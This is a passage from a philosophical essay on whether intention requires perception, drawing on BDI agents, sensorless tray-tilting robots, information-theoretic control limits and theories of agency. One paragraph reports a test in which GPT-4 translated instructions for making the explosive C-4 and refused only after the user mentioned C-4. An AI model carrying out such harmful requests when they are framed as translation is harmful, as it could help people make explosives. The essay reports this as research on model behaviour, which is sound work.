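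The agent could also guess. If it believes that post to Rome takes four days, it can conclude on Friday that the letter has arrived and drop the goal. Cohen and Levesque's conditions are about what the agent believes, so a guess can satisfy them. But the agent would draw the same conclusion if the letter had been lost on the way, so it needs news of the letter to stop reliably at the right time.

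By Cohen and Levesque's definition, an agent can give up a persistent goal only after it comes to believe that the goal is achieved or impossible. They also assumed that no agent holds a goal forever, so an agent with a persistent goal must eventually come to believe one or the other. An agent that gets no news and makes no guesses never will, which implies that it never had a persistent goal, even at the start.

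That can't be right about intention, because whether the agent intended something on Monday shouldn't depend on whether somebody repairs a cable on Friday. Creel also reports an objection by the computer scientist Munindar Singh that gives an independent reason to blame the assumption. Singh imagined having the persistent goal that Helmut Kohl, then the German chancellor, should be on top of Mount Everest. Suppose that Singh never comes to believe this will never happen, and that he is never wrong when he believes it has happened. Under the assumption, he must drop the goal some day, so he must some day believe, correctly, that Kohl is on the summit. Kohl will therefore get there even if neither man does anything to bring it about. Creel replaces the assumption with more limited ones. Without it, the agent with the broken connection can have a persistent goal.

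### Programs with a place for intentions

Engineers used the same ideas to build software. In a belief-desire-intention architecture, a program has separate parts for what it takes to be true, its goals and the courses of action it has chosen. *BDI Agents* (Rao and Georgeff, 1995) describes one such system, which was then being tested at Sydney airport with live radar data. It ran up to seventy or eighty agents at once, including one for each arriving aircraft and one that worked out the landing order.

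Rao and Georgeff explain why the third part is useful. The wind can change while the system is still calculating or while the aircraft are on their way. A program that recalculated everything after every change might never finish, and one that ran its first plan to the end might be following a plan that no longer worked. The system therefore stores its chosen plan and reconsiders it only when something important happens. Simplified a little, it repeats this cycle:

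1. Read the waiting list of events and work out the options.
2. Choose some options and add them to the intentions.
3. Carry out the next action, if one is due.
4. Collect any new events from outside.
5. Drop intentions that have succeeded.
6. Drop intentions that have become impossible.

The program would still run without step 4. Events inside the program also go on the waiting list, so it could keep forming intentions and acting on them. It would still go through steps 5 and 6 on every cycle, but with no new information about the aircraft, so it would be in the same position as the agent with the letter.

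Rao and Georgeff distinguish three kinds of commitment. A blindly committed agent refuses any change to its beliefs or desires that conflicts with what it has decided to do. A single-minded agent lets its beliefs change and drops its commitments accordingly. An open-minded agent lets its desires change too, and can drop commitments for that reason as well. The landing-order agent was single-minded. It kept to its sequence until it believed that all the aircraft had landed, or no longer believed that the next one could arrive on time. A change in the wind alone was not enough to make it drop the sequence. If no information came in, this agent would behave like a blindly committed one. An observer who saw it keep to a hopeless plan couldn't tell whether it was ignoring information or not receiving any.

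Their argument for giving the system information about its environment applies to jobs like air traffic control, where conditions change unpredictably and no single reading reveals everything. They don't claim that every agent with intentions needs such information. A program searching for a proof works under very different conditions.

### Ward and colleagues' test

The intentions in Rao and Georgeff's system are easy to find because the programmers stored them in a separate, labelled part. A language model has no such part. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, define intention in a way that doesn't require one. Their definition covers the intention with which an agent acts, as when someone waters her plants with the intention of making them grow. They distinguish this from an intention for the future, so the definition does not replace Bratman's account.

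On this account, an agent intends an outcome if the outcome is its reason for acting as it does. We can test this by supposing that the outcome is certain to happen even if the agent does something else. If the other action would then be at least as good for the agent, the agent intended the outcome. For example, Alice waters her plants, but if they were certain to grow anyway, she might as well stay on the sofa. So she intends to make them grow.

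In symbols, again slightly simplified, the main condition is:

EU(π) ≤ EU(π′, with Y fixed as it would be under π in the settings W)

EU is expected utility, the average value of the results to the agent, by the agent's own estimate. The policy π is the rule the agent uses to choose what to do, and π′ is another policy it could have followed. Y is a set of outcomes, and W is the set of circumstances in which those outcomes are held fixed. W is included because an agent may intend different things depending on how chance turns out. A further condition is that no smaller Y or W would do.

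One of their own cases shows the purpose of this last condition most clearly. Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance. The fire also destroys Alice's car, as Bob knew it would, but he doesn't care about the car either way. Suppose the insurance pays $50,000 and the garage was worth $20,000.

| What Bob does | What is certain to happen anyway | Value to Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Starts the fire | Nothing | 30,000 |
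| Leaves the garage alone | Nothing | 0 |
| Leaves the garage alone | He gets the payment | 50,000 |
| Leaves the garage alone | Alice loses her car | 0 |
| Leaves the garage alone | Both of these | 50,000 |

If the payment were certain, leaving the garage alone would be worth 50,000, which is more than 30,000, so Bob intended to get the payment. If only the loss of the car were certain, he would still do better by starting the fire, so he didn't intend to lose the car. Making both outcomes certain also raises the value of leaving the garage alone to 50,000, but the payment is enough by itself. The smallest set of outcomes therefore doesn't include the loss of the car, which remains a side effect.

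This calculation does not refer to perception. Ward and colleagues draw each case as a diagram in which arrows show what influences what. Arrows leading into the agent's decision, called information links, show what the agent observes before it decides. These links are optional, but the definition requires a path that leads from the decision to the outcome and on to something the agent values. Ward and colleagues also prove that for any diagram with such a path, including those in which the agent observes nothing, one can fill in the details so that the agent intends the outcome.

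On this definition, an agent could intend to bring something about without even minimal perception at the time. It must have beliefs about what its actions will cause, because the calculation uses the agent's own model of the world. The definition doesn't specify how the agent got those beliefs, so it neither supports nor undermines the sensing premise.

### Testing a system from outside

Input matters when researchers try to find out what a system intends. They usually can't directly observe how the system represents the world, so Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural version of the definition, which tests whether the system changes what it does when the outcome is guaranteed.

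The test was tried on GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023. The model was instructed to make the user say "banana" once. When the user asked what to have for breakfast, it hinted at a long yellow fruit. When the user's question already contained the word "banana", it agreed that a banana was a good choice. When the user suggested an apple instead, it went on hinting. By the test, GPT-4 intended to make the user say "banana" but not "apple". In another version, GPT-4 was told that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey". It steered the conversation towards monkeys and then to the fruit, which is the kind of reasoning about means that Bratman associates with a plan.

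A less satisfactory result came from asking GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making the explosive C-4. It translated them, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make C-4. Taken at face value, the change means that GPT-4 had intended to teach him. Ward and colleagues suggest that the model may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user mentioned C-4. Or the mention may have led it to put avoiding harm ahead of being helpful. Either way, the added sentence did more than make it certain that the user would know how to make C-4, and it is hard to think of a sentence that would do only that.

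What counts as a change is also unclear. Strictly, the test is whether the system's policy changes, but one could say that GPT-4 followed the same policy throughout and merely got different messages. Ward and colleagues assume that a difference in the meaning of the answers is enough. By that standard, a thermostat also passes the test for intending to warm a room, because it leaves the heating off if a wood stove has already warmed the room. Ward and colleagues accept that the test covers a very broad range of systems, and say that it is more appropriate the better a system can be modelled as a rational agent.

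The test can also miss intentions. Suppose that, just after the connection fails, a friend hands Maria a copy of the letter. The agent can't find out, so it keeps sending letters as before. Because its behaviour hasn't changed, it fails the test for having intended Maria to have the letter. Yet, given what it believes, the agent is sending letters for exactly that reason, and it could save the postage if it believed she was sure to get one anyway. Ward and colleagues prove that the two versions of their definition agree for an agent that responds in the best possible way to every change in its environment. An agent that gets no news can't do that. For such an agent, the version based on beliefs is the better guide, since people also keep trying to do things without knowing that someone else has already done them. The behavioural test requires input because it relies on changes in behaviour,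 which doesn't show that intention itself requires input.

### Rhymes

A language model produces one token at a time, which leaves open whether it plans beyond the next one. Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic examined this in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a couplet, about a man who saw a carrot and had to grab it, and the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers wanted to know whether it had chosen "rabbit" in advance or had written most of the line first and then looked for a rhyme.

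The researchers broke the activity inside the network down into "features", patterns that each correspond to something recognisable, such as a particular word or idea. The features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the end of the first line, before the model had written any of the second. To check that these features affected what the model wrote, the researchers suppressed "rabbit", and the model wrote a line that ended in "habit". When they also added a feature for "green", the model wrote a line that led sensibly to "green" as its last word, although the couplet no longer rhymed. Across 25 poems, swaps of this kind changed the last word as intended about 70% of the time.

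The intervention makes this good evidence. If the features had only been a by-product of reading the first line, changing them would not have changed the whole next line. The model had a state that stood for a word it hadn't written yet, and it chose the earlier words to fit that word. Finding means to an end is part of what plans do in Bratman's account. The evidence that the model had settled on a word is weaker, since "rabbit" and "habit" were both active, which looks more like having two candidates than having made a decision. The plan also covered only one line, but the model needed no input except the first line to form it.

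How much planning an intention takes may not have a sharp answer. Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, describes agency as a matter of degree along five dimensions:

- goal-directedness, or pursuing certain states in many different situations;
- autonomy, or acting without a prompt from someone else and learning about the world;
- efficacy, or affecting the world without someone else's help;
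- planning, or making decisions that depend on one another over time;
- intentionality, by which Dung means acting for reasons (a different use of the word from "aboutness").

A system can score high on one dimension and low on another. Dung notes that ChatGPT does nothing until someone prompts it, and that a language model that only produces text lacks even minimal efficacy, because a person has to act on what it writes. A model that can operate tools would score higher on efficacy. People with locked-in syndrome, who can communicate only with their eyes, also lack efficacy in Dung's sense, but they score high on every other dimension.

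Perception matters for some of these dimensions and not for others. Dung says that planning lets a system detach itself from its current inputs. Dung also proposes that a system acts for reasons if it has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons and revise or endorse them. The account of belief that Dung adopts requires sensitivity to new information, so a system that could never receive any would not meet this condition. But Dung presents the condition as sufficient for intentional agency and leaves open whether there are other ways to achieve it.

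### Stability and unity of purpose

One planned rhyme does not show that a model keeps to its plans. Goldstein and Levinstein are fairly confident that language models represent the world, but much less sure that the models have stable dispositions to act. They consider two views of beliefs and desires that both require some stability. On the first, a system has beliefs and desires if treating it as having them best explains its behaviour. On the second, it also needs internal states that play the right part in producing that behaviour.

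Goldstein and Levinstein's best evidence in favour comes from coding agents, which divide a large task into smaller ones, write and test programs, and try something else when a test fails. These agents often write a plan as a list and then follow it. Goldstein and Levinstein also cite a study by Mei and colleagues in which GPT-4 played a game where one player proposes how to split some money and the other can accept or refuse. After playing the proposer, GPT-4 asked for less when it played the responder. This is at least a sign that its earlier actions affect its later ones.

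Against this, they point out that users set the agents' goals, that a new session usually starts with no memory of the last one, and that training, the developer's instructions and the user's requests may conflict. They think instability may be the most serious threat. A small change in the wording of a request can make a model behave very differently, which makes it hard to see the model as pursuing one goal by various means.

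The first of these points is weaker than it looks, at least as an objection to attributing intentions to artificial agents. A travel agent who books a flight for a client intends to book it, even though the client chose the destination. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, describe AI agents in much the same position, with people mostly setting the final goal and the system free to choose subgoals and plans. A passenger in a driverless taxi gives the address but not every turn. Getting the goal from someone else might count against saying that the taxi wants to go there, but it counts less against saying that it has a plan for getting there.

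The lack of memory matters more for long-term plans than for short ones. A session may last long enough for an agent to form an intention, pursue it for several hours and finish. To keep a plan from January to May, the agent would need a record that outlasts the session. It could write the plan to a file and read it back, but then it would depend on input even to know what it intended. Anyone who edited the file could also change its plans, a risk that people who rely on diaries share to a lesser degree.

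Goldstein and Levinstein suggest two replies to the problem of instability. Each conversation may create a separate agent, so that the one playing chess wants to win and the one writing poetry has no interest in chess. Or a single goal, such as pleasing the user, may explain all the different answers. The first reply is useful only if an agent is stable within its conversation, and the second only if researchers can say in advance what would please the user. Otherwise any behaviour would fit. Goldstein and Levinstein consider the evidence inconclusive and say researchers should test how well models' strategies hold up when the prompt changes.

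In *Realist Representational Explanations of Agency Should Require Some Unity of Purpose* (2025), the philosopher Nicholas Shea explains why stability should count for so much. Dennett's intentional stance, a popular way to decide whether something is an agent, means predicting a system by treating it as having beliefs and goals. This works only if the system's behaviour is coherent, so the approach already requires coherence. Researchers who look instead for internal states that represent goals could find plenty of them in a system that kept defeating its own efforts. Shea therefore argues that an account based on internal states should require coherence explicitly. The more mechanisms a system has for making its goals consistent with each other, the more of an agent it is.

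Shea's own summary, *Representation and Agency*, gives the example of someone at a buffet who wants to eat a lot but also to have his friends think well of him. He has to weigh these goals against each other fairly steadily. If he holds back at one moment and piles up his plate the next, he will end up hungry and embarrassed. Shea adds that people are often incoherent, and that the danger of incoherence grows as a system gets better at pursuing goals, since it has more ways to undo its own work. This is a reason not to treat a coding agent's skill as proof of a unified purpose.

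The rhyme study found a state that steered one line. It didn't look for a mechanism that keeps a model's goals consistent over a long task, which Shea's argument requires. Such a mechanism need not involve perception. Suppose the agent writing to Maria Rossi is also instructed to spend as little as possible. If it hears nothing from Rome, each additional letter it pays for works against that second goal. A rule to send no more than two letters would prevent most of the waste, and the agent could follow it by counting the letters it sends.

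## Carrying out an intention without sensors

An agent that gets no information about its surroundings can form a plan and keep to it, and it can also handle some objects. A factory robot has to know which way round a part is lying before it can fit the part to anything, and it could find this out by looking. *An Exploration of Sensorless Manipulation* (Erdmann and Mason, 1988) described a robot that could instead turn some objects to a known orientation without any sensor to show how they were lying.

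### The tilting tray

The robot is an industrial arm that holds a tray. It works like this:

1. A program called the planner works out a series of tilts, using a simple model of how the object slides.
2. The object drops into the tray in a random orientation.
3. The arm tilts the tray, and the object slides into a wall, along a wall or into a corner. Some tilts leave it with fewer possible orientations than before.
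4. The arm makes the remaining tilts in the planned order.
5. After the last tilt only one orientation is possible, and the arm stops.

The arm makes the same series of tilts no matter how the object landed. Erdmann and Mason found that a suitable series exists for some objects but not for all, and reported that on the real arm "sometimes the programs work".

A robot with a camera could follow a rule such as "if the object points left, tilt right". Erdmann and Mason observe that their robot gets the same effect from "mechanical decisions". Depending on how an object is lying, it may slide freely along a wall or catch on the wall and turn, so the same tilt can have different effects even though the program contains no conditional rule.

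The tray does not sense the object. Its walls respond to the object, but no signal about it reaches the program that controls the arm, so the arm would make the same movements if the tray were empty. The program doesn't perceive the object, even in the weakest sense of "perception".

### Planning for every possible position

The planner can't find out where the object is, so it has to consider everywhere the object might be. For example, a ball might be anywhere in a plain rectangular tray. After a tilt to the left, the ball must be somewhere along the left wall. After a second tilt, towards the near side, it must be in the near left corner, wherever it started.

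In *Gaining Information Without Sensors*, LaValle gives a harder example, in which barriers glued to the tray get in the ball's way. A planner can solve it by searching through sets of positions. It starts with the set of all possible positions and, for each tilt, computes the set of positions where the ball could come to rest. It repeats this on the new sets until it finds one that contains only the target position. The solution takes six tilts.

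If the robot had a sensor, its plan would need a branch for each reading it might get. Without one, the robot learns nothing while it is working, so the plan is just a list of tilts. Knowing that certain movements have taken place can still reduce uncertainty. In *Nonprehensile Manipulation*, which describes the tray robot's success with an L-shaped Allen wrench, LaValle admits that this may seem absurd, since one would expect uncertainty only to grow when a robot acts blindly. The agent that posted a letter to Rome on Monday and concluded on Friday that it had arrived was reasoning in the same way, though the tray robot's conclusion is safer because walls are more predictable than the post.

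This kind of planning requires knowledge of the tray and the object, which someone or something must have acquired. A robot could acquire it through reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by rewards, but it would then receive signals from the world during training. So the tray is evidence that a robot can succeed without perceiving the object while acting, but not that it could succeed if neither it nor its makers had ever perceived anything.

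### Random tilts

Mannam, Volkov, Mason and colleagues (2019) removed the planning as well in *Sensorless Pose Determination Using Randomized Action Sequences*. In a computer simulation, they generated 43 random series of 50 tilts and ran each series from 10,000 random starting positions of an Allen key.

Mannam and colleagues measured uncertainty about the key's position as entropy, in bits. Entropy is 0 if the position is certain, and it rises by 1 bit each time the number of equally likely positions doubles. They divided the key's possible positions and orientations into 64 cells, so the entropy could be at most 6 bits. In 29 of the 43 series it fell to zero, meaning that the key finished in the same cell from every start. The average over all the series was close to zero by the 20th tilt. The best random series needed eight tilts, compared with five for Erdmann and Mason's plan.

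Random tilts can work because possible outcomes merge more easily than they separate. If two starting positions lead to exactly the same resting place, every later tilt has the same effect in both cases, so the outcomes stay the same. In a real tray, uneven friction and bouncing can separate them again.

The results on a real robot were weaker. An arm made the same series of 50 tilts 500 times, shaking the tray hard before each run to randomise the key's position. The entropy, measured on a coarser grid of 27 cells, started at about 3.9 bits and tended to fall, but did not reach zero. A camera above the tray recorded the key's position, but the choice of tilts did not depend on it. Mannam and colleagues attribute the difference from the simulation to real-world complications such as wear on the tray. This is plausible, because in their simulations the best series reached zero entropy on 10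 of 13 floors with slightly uneven friction, but on none of 7 floors with more uneven friction.

The random version shows that success is not enough to infer intention. The key can end up in the same place from every start, although nobody chose that place in advance or chose any tilt as a means of getting the key there. Bratman's planning agent chooses means to an end it has settled on. A robot making random tilts does not, but an observer who saw only the results might think that it did.

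### How much a sensor is worth

Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, proved a limit on how much a sensor can add to what a controller could achieve blindly:

ΔH_closed ≤ ΔH_open + I(X;C)

X is the state of the thing the controller acts on, such as the position of a wrench, and C is the action the controller chooses. H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x) is the entropy of X, where p(x) is the probability of state x and the sum is over all possible states. ΔH is the amount by which an action lowers this entropy. ΔH_closed is the reduction a controller achieves when it observes the state before choosing an action (closed-loop control). ΔH_open is the largest reduction a controller can achieve without observing the state (open-loop control).

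I(X;C) is the mutual information between the state X and the controller's action C, or how much the action reveals about the state. It equals H(X) − H(X|C), the uncertainty about the state minus the uncertainty that remains once the action is known. If the controller takes the same action in every state, I(X;C) is zero.

Suppose a wrench is equally likely to be in any of four positions. The entropy of its position is −4 × ¼ × log₂ ¼, which is 2 bits. Suppose also that the robot can make only reversible moves, which never take two different starting positions to the same final position. For example, a move might shift the wrench to the next position, or back to the first if it starts in the last. After any such move, the wrench is still equally likely to be in any of the four positions, so the uncertainty is still 2 bits.

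With a sensor that shows only whether the wrench is in positions 1 and 2 or in positions 3 and 4, the robot can move the wrench back two places if it is in 3 or 4 and otherwise leave it alone. The wrench is then in position 1 or 2, which leaves 1 bit of uncertainty. The sensor supplied 1 bit and the uncertainty fell by 1 bit, the most that the formula allows.

A robot needs no sensor if it can tilt the tray so that the wrench slides into the same corner from any of the four possible starting positions. The tilt reduces uncertainty about the wrench's location by 2 bits, although the robot learns nothing about where the wrench started.

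| What the robot can do | What the sensor shows | ΔH_open | I(X;C) | Largest possible fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible moves only | Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 bits |
| Reversible moves only | Which pair of positions | 0 | 1 | 1 bit |
| Reversible moves only | The exact position | 0 | 2 | 2 bits |
| A tilt into one corner | Nothing | 2 | 0 | 2 bits |

Sensing and sliding can therefore do the same job, and each can make the other more effective, which is why the exact definition of ΔH_open matters. Touchette and Lloyd's *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* defines it as the largest fall in uncertainty from any starting probabilities, not just the actual ones. Suppose tilt A moves a wrench from position 2 to position 1 and leaves it in place if it is in 1, 3 or 4. Tilt B moves it from 3 and 4 to 1, from 1 to 3, and from 2 to 4. If all four positions are equally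 likely, either tilt alone removes only half a bit of uncertainty. But a robot with the one-bit sensor can choose A when the wrench is in 1 or 2 and B when it is in 3 or 4. The wrench then always ends up in position 1, so the uncertainty falls by the full 2 bits.

This doesn't break the rule, even though half a bit plus one bit is only one and a half. ΔH_open is 1 bit, because tilt A would remove a whole bit if the wrench were already known to be in one of the first two positions, so the limit is 2 bits. A sensor can improve on what the robot would have done blindly by more than the sensor's own information, if it lets the robot use its movements at the right moment.

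The formula covers one round of observing and acting. In *Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems*, Cao and Feito (2012) explain that over several rounds only new information reduces the uncertainty further, so a sensor reading that repeats an earlier one does not reduce it.

An action can leave no uncertainty about the outcome and still fail. If a wrench always ends up in the wrong corner, its final position has zero entropy. Touchette and Lloyd accept that control requires more than reducing entropy, but the formula does identify tasks that are impossible without input. In a chaotic system, small differences grow at every step. If even the best available action doubles the range of places where an object might be, ΔH_open is −1. The controller then needs at least 1 bit from a sensor at each step just to stop the uncertainty from growing.

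Whether carrying out an intention requires sensory input depends on the task. Keeping a chaotic system steady requires a sensor, but getting a wrench into a corner may not. This difference comes from how the objects move, and it would be the same for a person, a robot or a machine without intentions.

### The cost of errors

So far the movements have mostly worked as planned. Suppose instead that a plan has 20 steps, each of which fails 10% of the time, independently of the others. If the agent can't correct anything, the probability that all 20 steps succeed is 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12. If it can detect failures and retry each failed step once, each step's chance of success rises to 0.99, and the whole plan's to 0.99²⁰, or about 0.82.

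An agent can sometimes get the same benefit without a sensor by doing every step twice. Tilting the tray towards a corner again does no harm if the wrench is already there. Later tilts may also bring back a wrench that an earlier tilt left in the wrong place, so the figure of 0.12 is too pessimistic for many trays. It is more realistic for a job such as assembling a clock, where each step depends on the one before and repeating a step could ruin the work.

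### Knowing when to stop

The tray robot stops because it has reached the end of its list. *Neural Dynamic Principles for an Intentional Embodied Agent* (Tekülve and Schöner, 2024) describes an agent that stops when it senses that it has reached its goal. The agent is a simulated vehicle with a camera and an arm, in a small world of paint buckets and cubes. By experimenting, it learns what colour a given paint produces on a given cube. It then uses this knowledge to make a colour its designers have set as its goal.

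Tekülve and Schöner borrow the term "condition of satisfaction" from Searle, meaning what has to be the case for an intention to be fulfilled. In their model, an active intention drives the agent's movements and sends a prediction of the result to a separate group of artificial neurons, which also receives signals from perception. The prediction alone is too weak to activate this group, but a prediction combined with a matching perception activates it, and the group then switches the intention off. In one simulation, the agent sprays a blue cube, the camera registers the change to purple, and the intention to paint ends.

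The model also has a "condition of dissatisfaction", which ends an intention that has failed. It can apply when time runs out or when the agent perceives something that doesn't match its prediction. In one run, the agent needed a cube of a certain colour but had none in its memory, so it explored. The first object it found in that colour was a bucket, so it kept exploring until it found a cube. A fixed list of movements could have worked here only if its author had known where everything was.

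The two designs can lead to opposite mistakes. If the wrench jams halfway, the tray robot completes its list and stops, just as it would after a success. If the painting agent's camera fails just before the paint lands, the agent can't detect that the cube has turned purple. If it had a time limit, it would presumably treat the attempt as a failure.

Even this agent can carry out some intentions without a signal from outside. When it tries to recall where a yellow bucket is, the intention succeeds once the location becomes active in its memory. The agent has to compare the result with the goal, but both are internal.

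Detecting success doesn't show that the agent intends anything. A thermostat also switches the heating off when the room reaches the right temperature. The painting agent is far more sophisticated, since it remembers, searches and recovers from failures. These abilities make it better at reaching a goal, but they don't settle whether it has an intention. Tekülve and Schöner call its states intentions, but they took the vocabulary from Searle to organise their model, and they describe the agent's goals as "entirely trivial and static".

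### Does action need guidance?

The tray example shows that a machine can reach a goal without sensing the object it acts on. It is a counterexample to the necessity thesis only if the machine tilts the tray intentionally. Frankfurt's account of action gives a reason to doubt that it does, because he held that a movement is an action only if the agent guides it while it is happening, whatever caused it.

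Di Nucci defends this idea in *Action, Deviance, and Guidance*, quoting Frankfurt's explanation that behaviour is purposive if some mechanism is ready to correct it when something interferes. The corrections don't have to take place. A driver coasting downhill may be happy with the car's speed and direction and never touch the controls, but he is still guiding the car because he is ready and able to intervene. Purposive behaviour is action only if the agent guides it. When a person's pupils widen in dim light, the widening is not an action because the mechanism that controls it is not the person.

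A driver who couldn't detect that the car was leaving the road couldn't correct its course. So guidance seems to require input, though not conscious experience. Di Nucci thinks control also explains why Davidson's climber did not intentionally let go of the rope, since he was not in control of his hands. But not everyone accepts guidance as the basis of action. *The Guidance Theory of Action*, a critical review, argues that Anscombe's approach can account for passive, automatic and habitual actions.

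On Frankfurt's view, the program that controls the tray doesn't guide the wrench. If someone took the wrench out halfway through, the arm would go on tilting an empty tray. Later tilts can bring the wrench back after a nudge, which might suggest that the tray itself makes corrections. But a ball in a bowl also rolls back to the bottom after a nudge, and few people would call that purposive. Even if the wrench's return were purposive, gravity and the tray's walls would be guiding it, and they aren't the agent, just as the muscles that move a person's pupils aren't the person.

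However, intentional action may not require guiding the wrench. Suppose a blindfolded woman has memorised a series of tilts that she knows will move the wrench where she wants it. The tray is so heavy that she can't feel the wrench moving. She makes the tilts, and the wrench ends up in the right place. She seems to have put it there intentionally, although she couldn't perceive it. Frankfurt can accept this, because he asks whether a person guides the movements of her body. The woman guides her arms, and the wrench moves as a result.

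Di Nucci also discusses a man who shoots at his enemy and misses, but wakes a herd of wild pigs that tramples the enemy to death. The man didn't kill his enemy intentionally, which Di Nucci explains by his lack of control over the pigs. But the woman doesn't control the wrench once it is sliding, either. A better explanation is that her plan relied on the way the wrench would slide, whereas the pigs played no part in the man's plan. If he had known that a shot would send the herd towards his enemy, and had fired for that reason, he would have killed him intentionally without controlling the pigs. It seems that someone can bring about a result intentionally, without monitoring it, if it comes about roughly as she planned.

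The blindfolded woman is therefore a better counterexample than the robot to the claim that people must perceive an object to act on it intentionally. She can still feel her own arms. An industrial arm normally has similar feedback, because it measures and corrects the angles of its joints. On Frankfurt's view, an arm without joint sensors would not be guiding its own movements.

If the arm has joint sensors, the woman and the robot both correct their own movements as they follow a series of tilts that somebody or something worked out in advance, and neither perceives the wrench. But she wants the wrench in the corner, while the robot's goal may belong only to its designers. If the robot intends nothing, the reason can't be that it lacks information about the wrench, because she lacks that information too.

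## Whether an agent must interact with its environment

The tray-tilting robot has never learned anything from the effects of its tilts. Some philosophers would deny that such a machine is an agent, however well it works, because they think an agent must act on its environment, take in the results and learn from them. If they are right, intentional action also requires this interaction, since only an agent can act intentionally. But a system could pass a test for agency and still have no intentions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy allows that beings incapable of intentional action may be genuine agents, and Pacherie (2026), in *Agency*, warns that simpler kinds of agency are hard to explain starting from intentional action.

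### Learning from consequences

Fred Dretske held that behaviour is action only if thought governs it, and that this requires learning. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, illustrates the idea with a bird that eats red pellets. Seeing a pellet puts the bird's visual system into a certain state. After a few tasty pellets, the bird learns to peck when its visual system is in that state, partly because the state correlates with red pellets. On Dretske's account, its pecking is now an action. A thermostat also has an internal state that correlates with low temperatures and turns the heating on, but the thermostat doesn't act, because its manufacturer made that state turn the heating on.

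Butlin thinks these conditions are too easy to meet. AlexNet, a neural network from 2012, sorts pictures into 1,000 categories. During training, it assigns a probability to each category for a given picture, and an automatic procedure then adjusts the network to make the correct label more probable. AlexNet thus learns to output "panda" when its internal activity has the pattern that pictures of pandas produce. This satisfies Dretske's conditions, but AlexNet doesn't seem to be pursuing anything.

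Butlin's explanation is that AlexNet's outputs do not affect its later inputs. If it labels a panda as a bear, it still gets the same next picture. AlexNet was trained by supervised learning, in which the system is given the correct label for each picture. In reinforcement learning, the system instead receives a numerical reward and a new input that depends partly on what it has just done. A system called DQN learned to play Atari games this way, with the screen's pixels as input and the score as reward.

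To play well, DQN has to learn that a move can be worth making even if it scores nothing at the time. It keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of the total reward that will follow if it takes action a in state s. After each move it shifts this estimate in the direction of the error:

R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

R is the reward the agent has just received, s′ is the new state, and a′ is the action the agent currently rates highest in that state. The number γ, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less.

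Suppose the system can take a coin, which ends the round with 10 points, or a key, which scores nothing but opens a door worth 100. Let γ be 0.9, let every estimate start at zero, and let the system correct each error in full. The first time it takes the key, the error is zero. After it opens the door, it values that action at 100. The next time it takes the key, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 100 − 0, or 90. It now values the key at 90 and the coin at 10 at most, so it prefers the key because of what the key leads to.

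Butlin calls such behaviour instrumental. On his view, an agent is anything that meets two conditions. First, it responds to different inputs in different ways partly because of learning. Second, the process that shapes its responses takes account of how its outputs affect later inputs, in a way that promotes reward over a whole series of exchanges.

This is minimal agency. Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, describes a more demanding form, which he thinks we can reasonably call action for reasons. Systems have it when they use a model of their environment to search ahead. DQN takes the key because taking it has led to points before. A system with a model could learn separately that keys open doors and that doors lead to points, and combine these facts the first time it found a key. That is much closer to the reasoning about means that Bratman expects of a planner.

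Both forms require input, but it need not be about the physical world. In reinforcement learning, the environment is whatever supplies the next state, which for DQN was a game program. An environment could also be a half-finished proof, since each new step changes what the system can prove next. If the proof existed only in the system's memory, it would be doubtful whether the system had an environment, and Butlin's definition doesn't settle that case.

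### Must an agent have learned?

Räz (2016), in *The Necessity of Learning for Agency*, bases his argument for the learning requirement on control. An agent has control only if the mechanism behind its behaviour is its own, and Räz thinks it becomes the agent's own through learning. His example is a program that defends a line against an attacker. Before each move, the attacker shows an arrow, and the program must block the attacker by moving the same way. At first the arrows mean nothing to the program. Each successful block strengthens the response that led to it, so the designers gradually hand over control. If they had written in the right responses, the program would have played just as well, but the designers would have controlled its responses.

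By this standard, the program that put aircraft in landing order at Sydney airport was probably not an agent, because programmers had written its rules, even though it had a labelled part that stored intentions. Butlin likewise excludes programs that only plan with a model someone else has supplied. Räz accepts that people are not agents at birth.

Dennett asked why the connection between a state and a behaviour must come from learning and not from evolution or design. Butlin accepts Dretske's learning requirement without fully defending it. One of its odd consequences concerns "swampman", a perfect replica of an adult human that forms by chance in a swamp. Butlin accepts that even if swampman is thirsty and walks to the nearest tap, he isn't yet an agent, because he has never learned anything. This is hard to believe unless one also thinks that without a history his thoughts can't be about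 taps.

A similar case already exists in industry. *Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) describes how DeepSeek used a large model to generate worked examples of reasoning, then trained a smaller model to reproduce them. Suppose the large model learned to solve problems by reinforcement learning and the small one only by copying. Butlin says that a system trained to mimic an agent in this way is not an agent itself, because consequences never shaped its own learning. On this view, two models could give identical answers and search ahead in the same way, yet only one of them might be an agent. But how a system acquired its dispositions seems less relevant to whether it intends something now than what its present states do.

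Even on Butlin's view, an agent doesn't have to keep learning. He still counts a system as an agent after its engineers have stopped training it, because its earlier learning explains what it does. An agent can therefore meet the learning requirement with past input alone. It needs present input because the other part of his definition requires an agent to respond selectively to inputs.

Butlin claimed in 2022 that models trained only to predict text are not agents. When such a model writes a paragraph, each word it produces becomes part of its next input, but during training its guesses did not affect the text that came next. The model might still learn to look ahead, but Butlin thinks this would not be agency if it served only to predict the next word, so planning a rhyme would not be enough on its own.

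That conclusion doesn't apply to the software agents of 2026. According to *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026), developers increasingly train models with reinforcement learning on whole sequences of tool use. If a model has learned through reward to look up fares before trying to book, it has learned to produce one output because of what that output makes possible later. Such a model seems to meet Butlin's conditions for minimal agency.

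### The enactive conditions

Enactivists take a stricter view, modeled on living things. They hold that minds arise from how organisms maintain themselves and deal with their surroundings. In 2009, Barandiaran and two colleagues proposed three conditions for agency, which Barandiaran and Almendros later applied to ChatGPT.

| Condition | What it demands | How a bacterium meets it | What they find in ChatGPT |
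|---|---|---|---|
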